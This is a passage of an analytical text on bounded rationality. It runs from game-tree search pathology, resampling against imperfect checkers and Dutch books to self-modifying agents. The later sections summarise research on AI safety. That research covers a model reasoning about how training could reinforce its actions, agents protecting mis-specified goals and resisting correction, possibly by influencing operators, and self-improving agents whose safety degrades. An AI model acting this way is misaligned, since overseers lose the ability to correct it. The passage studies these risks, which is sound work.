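The model's two-valued scores also exaggerate the problem. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, gave positions real-number values with random noise added, and deeper search then reduced the error. With such values, positions far down the tree are often clearly won or lost, and modest noise rarely makes a won position look lost or the reverse. The pathology came back when the scale had too few distinct values, because minimax discards the extremes at every level until hardly any differences remain.

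Looking further ahead is more likely to reduce accuracy when each turn offers more moves. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports this effect in a five-move version of Pearl's game. Looking three moves ahead instead of one raises accuracy from 84% to 89% when each turn offers two options, but lowers it from 68% to 64% when each turn offers six.

The effect sometimes occurs in real games too. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in two chess endgames, a modified form of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game for one player. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) report in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that it affected 5.5 to 9.2% of the chess positions and 19.7% of the 8-puzzle positions. In kalah, it occurred throughout the game when players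 had enough moves to choose from.

Two designs try to avoid the problem. One, in Nau's 1983 paper, treats each score as an independent probability of winning and combines the probabilities instead of taking the highest and lowest values. In Pearl's game it chose correctly more often than minimax and showed no pathology, but it won only slightly more of the 3,200 games the two methods played against each other.

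Zuckerman and colleagues keep minimax but track the likely error alongside each score. Suppose the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time and a player has two possible moves. Looking one move further lowers the error to 1% if both moves win and to 9% if only one wins, but raises it to 19% if both lose. Their program stops searching where going deeper would add error, which is a simple form of the metalevel rationality described earlier. In their experiments, it chose more accurately than ordinary minimax, and in one kalah setting it did better at every depth.

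### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, use Monte Carlo tree search instead. The program repeatedly follows a path down the tree from the current position, adds one new position, scores it, and updates the average score of every position on the path. In the standard version, UCT, it chooses the move at each step with the highest total of average score so far and a bonus for rarely tried moves. With unlimited search, UCT is guaranteed to identify the best move.

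Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether more search always helps before that limit. They generated artificial games in which a player with a winning position always has at least one winning move. Each other move loses with a fixed probability, the critical rate, which can range from 0, where no move spoils a win, to 1, where all but one do. They drew evaluation scores from the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. For each setting, they created 500 games up to 50 moves deep and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 steps.

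At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT's choices worse for every number of moves per position, every source of scores and every size of exploration bonus tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the bonus was large, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

Unlike the cause in Pearl's model, this one can operate even when every score is correct. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at a critical rate of 1, a large enough bonus makes UCT pathological even with a perfect evaluation. The bonus spreads the search evenly over the tree, and a few levels down, the share of winning positions is almost the same under a good move as under a bad one. With two moves per position, that share approaches two thirds at levels where the first player moves and one third at the others. UCT averages over all these positions, so the difference between the moves' average scores shrinks.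 The theorem requires a very large bonus, about 330 for a search of 100 positions, but the experiments often showed the effect with much smaller bonuses.

It is less certain whether this matters in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate critical rates in chess and found rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled, but they did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess. Many losing chess moves give away a piece at once, which an evaluation function can easily detect, whereas the artificial games have no such obvious blunders. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise users to plot performance against search effort in their application before relying on more search.

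### Sampling until a checker accepts

Language models can also search, by generating many answers to a question and keeping one that a checker accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, trace some of the enthusiasm for this method to evidence that the share of tasks with at least one correct answer rises predictably as the number of answers per task grows over several orders of magnitude. With a perfect checker, a program could keep generating answers until it found a correct one. But the checkers available for much coding and reasoning work are unit tests, which run a program on selected cases, or other language models, and both sometimes accept wrong answers.

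Suppose each sample is independently right with probability r, and the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The probability that the first accepted answer is right is

r / (r + (1 − r)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so on any one problem, more sampling makes the checker more likely to accept an answer but does not make the accepted answer more reliable. If f is 0.1, an accepted answer is right 91% of the time when r is 0.5, but only 9% of the time when r is 0.01. Accepted answers are therefore least reliable on hard problems, which need the most sampling.

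This can make extra sampling harmful across a set of problems. Take 50 problems with r = 0.5 and 50 with r = 0.01, and let the program return no answer if the checker rejects every sample. The expected results are:

| Maximum samples per problem | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 17.4 | 25.2 |
| 10 | 48.6 | 35.6 | 12.9 |
| No limit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.1 |

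If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is three samples. By then the program has answered most of the easy problems, and further sampling mainly adds wrong answers to the hard ones. The program should sample without limit if wrong answers do no harm. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the extra accepted answers are more likely to be wrong than right and wrong answers do enough harm.

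A stricter checker changes the advice. If it accepted one in 1,000 wrong answers instead of one in ten, 91% of the accepted answers to the hard problems would be right, and more sampling would keep helping. A program that checks formal proofs is close to an ideal checker, since it accepts only arguments that follow its rules.

Some systems instead score all the samples and keep the highest-scoring one. Drawing more samples then also gives the program more chances to find an answer that the checker badly overrates, which is a form of over-optimizing an incomplete goal. The extra samples can therefore lower accuracy even on a single problem. Under the assumptions above, this cannot happen when the program stops at the first accepted answer.

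## Partly coherent beliefs and preferences

Search and sampling can go wrong because a single score is inaccurate. An agent's beliefs and preferences can also conflict with one another. An ideal agent has no such conflicts. It is coherent, meaning that its beliefs obey the axioms of probability and its preferences obey the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Under the probability axioms, every statement has a probability from 0 to 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. The preference axioms require preferences to be complete, so that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, so that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z. Two further axioms govern gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent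 whose preferences obey all four axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

No person is coherent in this sense. A coherent agent gives logical truths probability 1, so it is certain of every mathematical theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, points out that most people would understandably give an unproved theorem a probability of 0.5.

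### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent whose degree of belief in a statement is p will buy or sell, at a price of p, a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. If its beliefs break the probability axioms, a bookmaker can combine such trades into a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey originated the argument but mentioned it only in passing, and Bruno de Finetti later used the word "coherent" for beliefs that are not open to a Dutch book.

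Now suppose that the evidence supports 0.5 for A and 0.3 for "A and B", but some bias keeps the agent's belief in "A and B" at 0.6. The agent can still choose its belief in A. If it follows the evidence and chooses 0.5, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on "A and B" for 0.60 and buy a bet on A from it for 0.50:

| | A and B both true | Only A true | A false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet bought on "A and B" | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
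| Bet sold on A | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.10 | −1.10 | −0.10 |

The agent loses at least 0.1 in every case because it believes "A and B" more strongly than it believes A. If it raises its belief in A to 0.6, it sells the second bet for 0.60 and the totals become 0, −1 and 0, so it can still lose but is no longer certain to. Giving A its ideal value therefore exposes the agent to a guaranteed loss that the wrong value of 0.6 avoids.

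The ideal value is still more accurate on average. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, which for a belief p is (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. The expected total error of the two beliefs, using the probabilities the evidence supports, is 0.55 when the belief in A is 0.5 and 0.56 when it is 0.6.

The two standards disagree because only the accuracy score is separable. It has a separate term for the belief in A, so the best value for that belief is 0.5 whatever the agent believes about "A and B". The sure loss depends on both beliefs. If a is the belief in A and c is the belief in "A and B", the sure loss is c − a when c is larger than a and zero otherwise. Someone who cares about both standards might minimize the squared error plus w times the sure loss. If c is stuck at 0.6, the best value of a is then 0.5 + w/2, up to a maximum of 0.6.

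How large w should be depends on who the agent deals with. A bookmaker who knows only the agent's prices needs a Dutch book to be sure of a profit, and raising a to 0.6 prevents that. If the bookmaker also knows the evidence, they can sell the agent overpriced bets. With one bet on each statement, the agent's expected loss is then 0.3 if a is 0.5 and 0.4 if a is 0.6.

As with the toy agent, the limit here fixes one variable's level, so the example is not strictly an instance of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, constructs one that is. The usual Bayesian rules do not fit the theorem, because an agent either satisfies them or does not, and the theorem needs continuous variables. Daoust therefore works with distances from the rules. An agent has beliefs x, y and z in A, B and not-B, and knows that A and B are independent and have a joint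 probability of 0.5. It tries to minimize

(xy − 0.5)² + (y + z − 1)²,

subject to a limit on which beliefs it can combine, xy + yz + zx = 1. The best beliefs are 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352, with a distance of zero. Daoust then adds a second constraint that breaks one of the two ideal conditions. The best beliefs become 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, with a distance of about 0.02, and they break the other condition too.

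The theorem can therefore apply to beliefs, but the second constraint is not a familiar limitation of people or machines. Daoust also grants that limits on mental operations, which research on bounded rationality usually studies, are hard to express as constraints on beliefs.

### Which repairs are sure to help

Staffel's book argues that imperfect thinkers should try to approximate ideal rationality. The main support for this view comes from *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel 2017). De Bona and Staffel measure how incoherent a set of beliefs is by its distance from the nearest coherent set. They prove that, for suitable measures, moving straight towards that coherent set improves accuracy whatever the facts are.

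In the example, the nearest coherent beliefs to 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.55 for both statements. Moving there changes the total squared error as follows:

| Beliefs in A and in "A and B" | A and B both true | Only A true | A false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.410 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.505 | 0.605 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.320 | 0.520 | 0.720 |

The second row is better than the first in every column by at least 0.005, which is also the squared distance between the two sets of beliefs. The degree of incoherence, measured this way, always equals the largest gain in accuracy that the agent could be sure of making. Moving from the first set of beliefs to the second also removes the sure loss. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, describes these two benefits as Staffel's answer to why less incoherence is better, though he thinks her strategy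 needs a small change.

Other ways of becoming coherent come with no such guarantee. The third row is fully coherent, but it is less accurate than the first if A is false. The agent in the example also cannot make the guaranteed improvement, because that requires lowering the belief that is stuck. In a passage Daoust quotes, Staffel herself observes that thinkers who cannot comply with one principle of rationality must break others to minimize their irrationality.

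Learning raises a similar problem. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, argues that imperfect agents do not always get the best results by forming new beliefs as ideal agents do. In the running example, the agent believes A to degree 0.5 and "A and B" to degree 0.6. If it learns that A is true, Bayesian updating would give it a belief in B of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which is not a probability. If it first made itself coherent by raising its belief in A to 0.6, it would become certain of B, but the evidence supports only 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

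### Rules for fallible thinkers

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo argues that fallible thinkers need different rules, not just relaxed versions of the ideal ones. He distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how a flawless thinker would behave, from norms of compensation, which imperfect thinkers should follow to make up for their flaws. In *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, Schwarz gives the example of dividing a restaurant bill, where an ideal agent would waste time by checking the sum but a person often should check it.

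DiPaolo applies the distinction to disagreement. Suppose two people study the same evidence about a defendant, and one becomes confident of guilt and the other of innocence. If the first assessed the evidence correctly, an ideal thinker in that position would ignore the other's opinion. A fallible thinker should become less confident, because the disagreement suggests they may have made a mistake.

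Schwarz is inclined to agree, but doubts DiPaolo's account of when norms of compensation apply. DiPaolo holds that they apply to anyone disposed to make mistakes. Schwarz replies that someone who makes mistakes only because they don't try should arguably just follow the ideal norm. It is also unclear whether the thinker must actually be at risk of error or need only have reason to suspect it.

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem gives DiPaolo less support than the name "second-best epistemology" suggests. Daoust points out that DiPaolo describes the ideal by its features, such as full coherence, whereas the theorem concerns relationships between variables. If a host plans a party for 100 guests and nobody comes, baking cake for 100 would reproduce a feature of the ideal party but would be a mistake. The ideal relationship, one piece per guest, still gives the right answer, which is no cake. DiPaolo's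 cases don't need the theorem, because it is clear without it why a fallible person should check a bill.

Lawson (2022), in *The Epistemology of Second Best*, extends the worry to evidence. Complete evidence, properly used, gives the most accurate judgment, but Lawson argues that a larger incomplete body of evidence can lead to a worse decision than a smaller one, even if the extra evidence is free. This can happen in a particular case, such as when a detective's next clue is misleading. But an ideal agent never expects looking at free evidence to make its decision worse, a guarantee that doesn't extend to an agent that misjudges the weight of evidence.

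### When better methods are less coherent

De Bona and Staffel compare finished sets of beliefs and leave out the work of producing them. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that coherence and accuracy often conflict when we compare methods of thinking instead.

One of his examples is a car buyer who looks at price first and considers safety only to break a tie. This buyer's choices are transitive but rather silly, since the cheapest car always wins. A natural improvement is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and compare safety in those cases, ignoring differences of one star or less. Now consider three cars:

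| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The improved method chooses A over B and B over C on safety, but C over A on price, creating a cycle that the cruder method cannot produce. Take-the-best, which decides by the first cue that separates two options, works like the cruder method. Thorstad suggests making it more accurate by continuing until one option is ahead by two cues, and shows that this can also produce cycles.

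Using several decision methods has a similar effect. A shopper might compare two cereals carefully, then buy the better one out of habit until the next review. Meanwhile, its maker shrinks the box and raises the price. When the shopper compares the cereals again, they switch to the other one, although neither has changed since the week before. A shopper who always decided by quality alone would be more consistent, but would keep buying the first cereal even though it is now worse value.

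Thorstad adds that people show many forms of incoherence that are less common in other animals, and that researchers find them mostly in the more sophisticated species. He takes this to suggest that complex thinking brings both better decisions and more opportunities for conflict. His examples show that the trade-off exists, but not how often it occurs or how much accuracy is at stake. He says a fully general argument would require assessing a whole lifetime of judgments and decisions.

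The two sets of results are compatible. Moving towards the nearest coherent beliefs improves accuracy once an agent has found them, but finding them can be very hard. Even deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case quickly. A bounded agent may do better to spend that effort gathering evidence.

### Will exploitation make AI systems coherent?

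The car buyer's cycle could be expensive. A dealer could offer to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging a $50 fee each time in addition to settling the difference in price. The buyer would accept each offer and end up with the original car and $150 less. Philosophers call this scheme a money pump.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro based an argument about AI on losses of this kind. A system with conflicting preferences wastes resources, so if it can inspect and modify itself, it has a reason to remove the conflicts. Omohundro concluded that advanced systems will tend to represent their preferences by a utility function and maximize its expected value. The argument matters for safety because it would let researchers predict how future systems behave without knowing their designs.

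The philosopher Adam Bales examined a version of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). According to this version, advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and an agent can do so only by acting as if it maximizes expected utility, so advanced AI will act this way. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but he thinks the way it fails is informative about how to model advanced systems.

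One weakness is that an agent can avoid exploitation without becoming coherent. The car buyer could keep the same preferences but refuse to take back any car already given up, which would stop the money pump before it completed a cycle. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a similar rule in 2023 for agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent might prefer Rome with €10 to Rome without it, but have no preference between Oslo and either of these. It could then trade Rome with €10 for Oslo, and Oslo for Rome without the money. The rule prevents this by stopping the agent from choosing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

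*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It is not necessary because designers could build tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences that do not fit any single utility function. It is not sufficient because it does not settle which preferences are acceptable. The paper also holds that the theory is of little help in predicting what an AI system will do. One reason to agree is that if utility can depend on an agent's whole history, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The theory therefore makes predictions only when combined with assumptions about what the agent values.

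Omohundro's argument still has some force, because developers and competitors will put pressure on systems that repeatedly lose money in the same way, and a capable system may well correct such faults itself. But this pressure acts only on incoherence that the system encounters and that causes losses. It also does not necessarily make the system steadily less exploitable. For example, an agent that assigns probability 0.6 to both A and "A and B" is coherent. If it corrects the first to 0.5, as the evidence supports, it becomes open to a Dutch book because it now considers "A and B" more likely than A.

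### Are larger models more coherent?

Researchers have tested whether language models are coherent, with results that seem to conflict. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices. Random choices would produce cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and occurred in less than 1% of sets for the largest. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers conclude that models form increasingly coherent value systems as they become more capable.

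*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's nearly opposite proposal from 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, in ways that a single goal describes less well. The researchers gave models the same tasks repeatedly and, as in the portfolio example, split their errors into bias (repeating one wrong answer) and variance (switching between answers). "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance.

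This share rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, even after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models had a higher share. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so variance came to account for most of the error. The researchers liken failures due to bias to consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and failures due to variance to industrial accidents.

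Both findings can be true, because a model may rank outcomes consistently in a short questionnaire and still act erratically during a long task. Omohundro's argument is about action, so consistent questionnaire answers support it only indirectly.

Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence as the axioms define it, and it can rise because a model improves. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability q, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its squared bias is (1 − q)², its variance is q(1 − q), and its total error is 1 − q. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore q, the model's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, so does error-incoherence. Variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but squared bias falls proportionally more, from 0.16 to 0.01.

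## Self-modification: from a perfect maximizer to a nearly perfect one

Omohundro's 2008 essay also predicted that advanced systems would protect their goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its goals if its future self still pursues them, so even an agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to leave them alone. Researchers later turned this argument into a theorem about agents that optimize perfectly, but given enough time, the theorem's guarantee can fail completely for agents that are only nearly perfect.

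### An agent that chooses its successor

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled an agent that can rewrite itself at any time. Each of its actions combines something it does in the world with a choice of the policy that will select its next action. To stay as it is, the agent picks its current policy again. In a variant, it picks its next utility function, and its later policies follow from that. The researchers deliberately overstated the agent's power to modify itself, since an agent that is safe with unlimited power to do so is also safe with less.

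The agent adds up utility over an endless future. Each step gives it between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less: utility n steps away has γⁿ times the weight of utility now. An agent that gets 1 at every step therefore has a total of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 100 if γ is 0.99 and 10 if γ is 0.9. No agent can get more than this.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which such an agent might evaluate its options:

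| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy | Seeks changes that make its goal easier |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

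Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent will use the bug, because its future self will then rate every situation as perfect. After that it has no interest in chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its high scores. An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, so it sees no difference between using the bug and leaving it alone, and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it wants to win and predicts that its altered self would have no reason to.

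### Why a perfect optimizer stays safe

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is about realistic agents. It assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility depend only on what happens in the world, not on how the agent has modified itself. Under this assumption, if the initial policy is optimal, then at every later step the current policy chooses an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen.

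The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal, and consider a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation that might come next. Switching to this successor is worth less than taking the same action in the world and keeping the current policy, so an optimal policy will not choose it. Any successor it does choose must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

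The agent can still change itself in harmless ways, for instance by rewriting its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) showed that agents of this general kind need not change their utility functions, but according to Everitt and colleagues, that result establishes only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily, and a designer needs that coverage to rule out accidents.

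The theorem has limits even for ideal agents. It does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the result of the game, since that changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, the agent will protect it and resist human correction. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent reaches. A successor may act disastrously in situations that its predecessors' choices rule out, which is harmless if the agent never makes a mistake but may not be if it could reach those situations by mistake.

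### What a small error allows

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but let the agent make slightly suboptimal choices. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. Now suppose that at step t the agent's policy is worse than the best one by an amount δ, counting utility from step t onwards and averaging over what the agent might have observed. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t−1)δ. The agent is an ε-optimizer at step 1, so

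γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

The loss also cannot exceed the most that anyone could gain, 1/(1 − γ). The worst-case loss at step t is therefore

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0, the bound is zero at every step, in line with Everitt and colleagues' theorem. With any positive ε, it grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, like a debt with compound interest. For ε = 0.01 it takes these values:

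| Step | γ = 0.99 (maximum loss 100) | γ = 0.9 (maximum loss 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.074 |
| 60 | 0.018 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 900 | 84 | 10 |

The bound reaches its maximum after about 917 steps when γ is 0.99 and after about 67 when γ is 0.9. More accurate optimization delays this but does not prevent it. At γ = 0.99, each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 229 steps.

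Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come very close to this bound. In their example, one action gives a utility of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent replaces each policy with the next in a long series. With the numbers above, the first 917 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad one. From step 918 on, the agent gets nothing, which is a loss of 100 measured at that step. Discounted to step 1, that loss is only 0.99⁹¹⁷ × 100, or just under 0.01, so the agent qualifies as an ε-optimizer.

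Because the bound is an average, failure can also come much sooner in particular cases. A successor that fails completely, but only after an observation with a probability of one in 10,000, reduces expected utility by at most 0.01. An ε-optimizer could therefore choose that successor at the first step.

### The same agent without self-modification

In the example, the first policy always takes the good action, and only its distant successors fail. If the agent could not modify itself, it would keep the first policy and get 1 at every step. Tětek and colleagues find that, in general, an agent that cannot modify itself loses at most ε through imperfect optimization, however long it runs.

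This comparison requires the fixed agent to be within ε of the best in every situation it might face, not only at the start. A fixed policy can also depend on the step number. If it takes the good action 917 times and the bad action from then on, it is within 0.01 of the best at step 1 but fails at step 918 without ever modifying itself. Self-modification adds a way for an agent to lose a policy that was good in every situation. If each new policy were within ε of the best when it took over, the loss would never exceed ε, but an imperfect agent may choose new policies that do not meet that standard.

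Tětek and colleagues doubt that an agent in their model would be more cautious if it knew about its own errors, because any reasoning it does about them is subject to the same errors. They leave open whether this knowledge would help in a model where the agent can reason about its own limits more accurately than about everything else.

### Errors in goals, beliefs and patience

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong information. Here the possible loss does not grow with time. Such an agent picks successors that are exactly optimal by its own standards, so the induction still works and its mistakes stay the same size. These are the worst-case bounds when the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the most anyone can lose is 100:

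| Error | Formula for the bound | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimization, ε = 0.01 | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Utility wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Probabilities of the next observation wrong by up to ε = 0.01 | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99 | about (2 × 0.99ᵏ − 1)/(1 − 0.99), where 0.98ᵏ = ½ | 42 |

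A loss that does not grow can still be very large. An agent whose beliefs are off by one percentage point can lose almost everything from the start, because small errors about each step add up to large errors about the distant future.

For example, suppose the agent must choose permanently between two machines. The first pays 1 at every step forever, but the agent believes the machine has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. The second pays 1 immediately and then nothing, but the agent believes the machine has a 1% chance per step of starting to pay for good. With γ = 0.99, the agent values the first machine at 50.3 and the second at 50.7, so it picks the second and gets a discounted total of 1 instead of 100.

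An agent with the same false beliefs and a discount factor of 0.98 values the reliable machine at 33.6 and the useless one at 17.4, so it chooses correctly. Its discount factor is wrong, but caring less about the distant future also makes it rely less on its worst predictions. Lipsey and Lancaster warned about this pattern, in which correcting one fault while another remains makes the outcome worse. Tětek and colleagues similarly note that adjusting the discount factor can sometimes improve their bound for agents with several errors at once.

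Whether a loss grows does not depend on its size. A perfect optimizer with the utility error may fall 2 short of the best possible total at every step, but never more. An agent that falls 2 short because it optimizes imperfectly could lose everything after about 390 steps.

### How much the worst case matters

The bound describes the worst an ε-optimizer could do, and most would probably do much better. In the example, the agent adopts a series of policies that turn bad as early as its error allows. Nothing in the model makes the agent prefer such a series, and random errors would rarely produce one. Tětek and colleagues agree that the analysis could be quite different if errors were random. They analyzed the worst case to find out whether a formal guarantee is possible.

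They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody can correct it. Unlimited self-modification is more plausible than it sounds, since an agent might change itself indirectly by exploiting bugs or influencing its operators, and small changes can add up over time. The assumption that nobody can correct the agent matters more, because the bound does not apply if operators notice the decline at step 600 and restore an earlier version.

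The result also depends on what discounting is for. Measured from step 1, the agent in the example loses less than 0.01 out of 100. If its owner cares that much less about later steps, the agent has served them almost perfectly. The deterioration is a problem only if the discount factor is a convenience. It often is, since designers may discount because planning for the distant future takes too much computation or because undiscounted totals can be infinite. A small loss measured from step 1 doesn't help people who depend on the agent at step 918.

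Even a perfect optimizer could serve those people badly. With γ = 0.99, it would give up all utility after the first 917 steps if doing so gained it an extra 0.01 now. Everitt and colleagues' theorem ensures only that it does not make such sacrifices by accident when it modifies itself. Some of the danger that Tětek and colleagues describe therefore comes from using a discounted goal in place of the real one, and would remain even if the agent optimized perfectly.

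### Goals and safety in systems that change themselves

Current AI systems can already influence what they or their successors become, though less directly than the agents in these models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organization Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, without prompting, about how its actions might affect later training. In one pattern, the model considers that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely. This resembles the foresight of a realistic agent. The model seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, but the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

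*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the most direct test of goal stability. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, and decided when to stop. Across 54 experiments, the models kept endorsing honesty, clarity and curiosity in their prompts, even in one run with more than 100 revisions. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiments measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. The underlying model also stayed the same throughout each run, so its original training could keep steering new prompts towards the same values.

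Studies of behaviour are less encouraging. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that saved lessons from past tasks and used them in new ones. After three rounds, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. The researchers also measured the safety of two models every ten steps as they trained on problems the models had generated themselves, and found a gradual decline over 200 steps.

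That probably has a different cause from the steady deterioration in Tětek and colleagues' model, although the two look similar. The training rewarded success at tasks but not refusing harmful requests, so even a perfect optimizer might have stopped refusing them. An agent whose utility function leaves something out is a better comparison.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found another way self-improvement can go wrong. They had language models repeatedly edit programs that must check permissions before acting. Some edits saved time by storing the result of an earlier check. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that permission could lapse without the program detecting it. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because it had scored well under the old rules, even though the archive contained a correct program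 each time. When the researchers rescored the archive under the new rules, the system selected programs that passed the main tests in all 48 runs, though five of them failed extra tests, three by acting without permission.

A faulty rule for replacing programs also prolonged failures. When the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, one version of the system kept running the current program even though the tests had shown it to be unsafe. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14 such cases. The original was known to be correct in these experiments, an advantage that designers of more complex systems may not have.

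These studies cover at most a few hundred changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, treats it as an open question whether goals and constraints last through longer sequences.

### Checking each change before adopting it

One design for avoiding bad changes is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the total risk of error over the agent's lifetime.

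The limit has to cover the whole sequence because small risks accumulate. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, an agent that tries 40 useless changes has an 87% chance of adopting at least one. Wu and colleagues instead divide a total risk of, say, 5% among all the tests the agent will ever run. In one of their schedules, test k gets a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the agent runs. This agent's allowance for error therefore shrinks at every step, unlike that of an ε-optimizer, which grows.

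In one experiment, the agent adjusted the settings of a program for numerical integration. When it checked each change only quickly, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. None of 2,000 runs did so with the full test, which also led to slightly better final settings but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change worked equally well here and needed fewer evaluations, so the experiment supports careful testing more than it supports a lifetime limit.

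The limit made a difference in noisier simulations. It cut the share of runs with a non-improving change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the non-improving changes it blocked had no effect, and the agent ended up with lower utility because it also rejected useful changes. One small but real improvement had a 29% chance of passing the test at the ordinary 5% level, but only a 5% chance at the level allowed for the tenth test.

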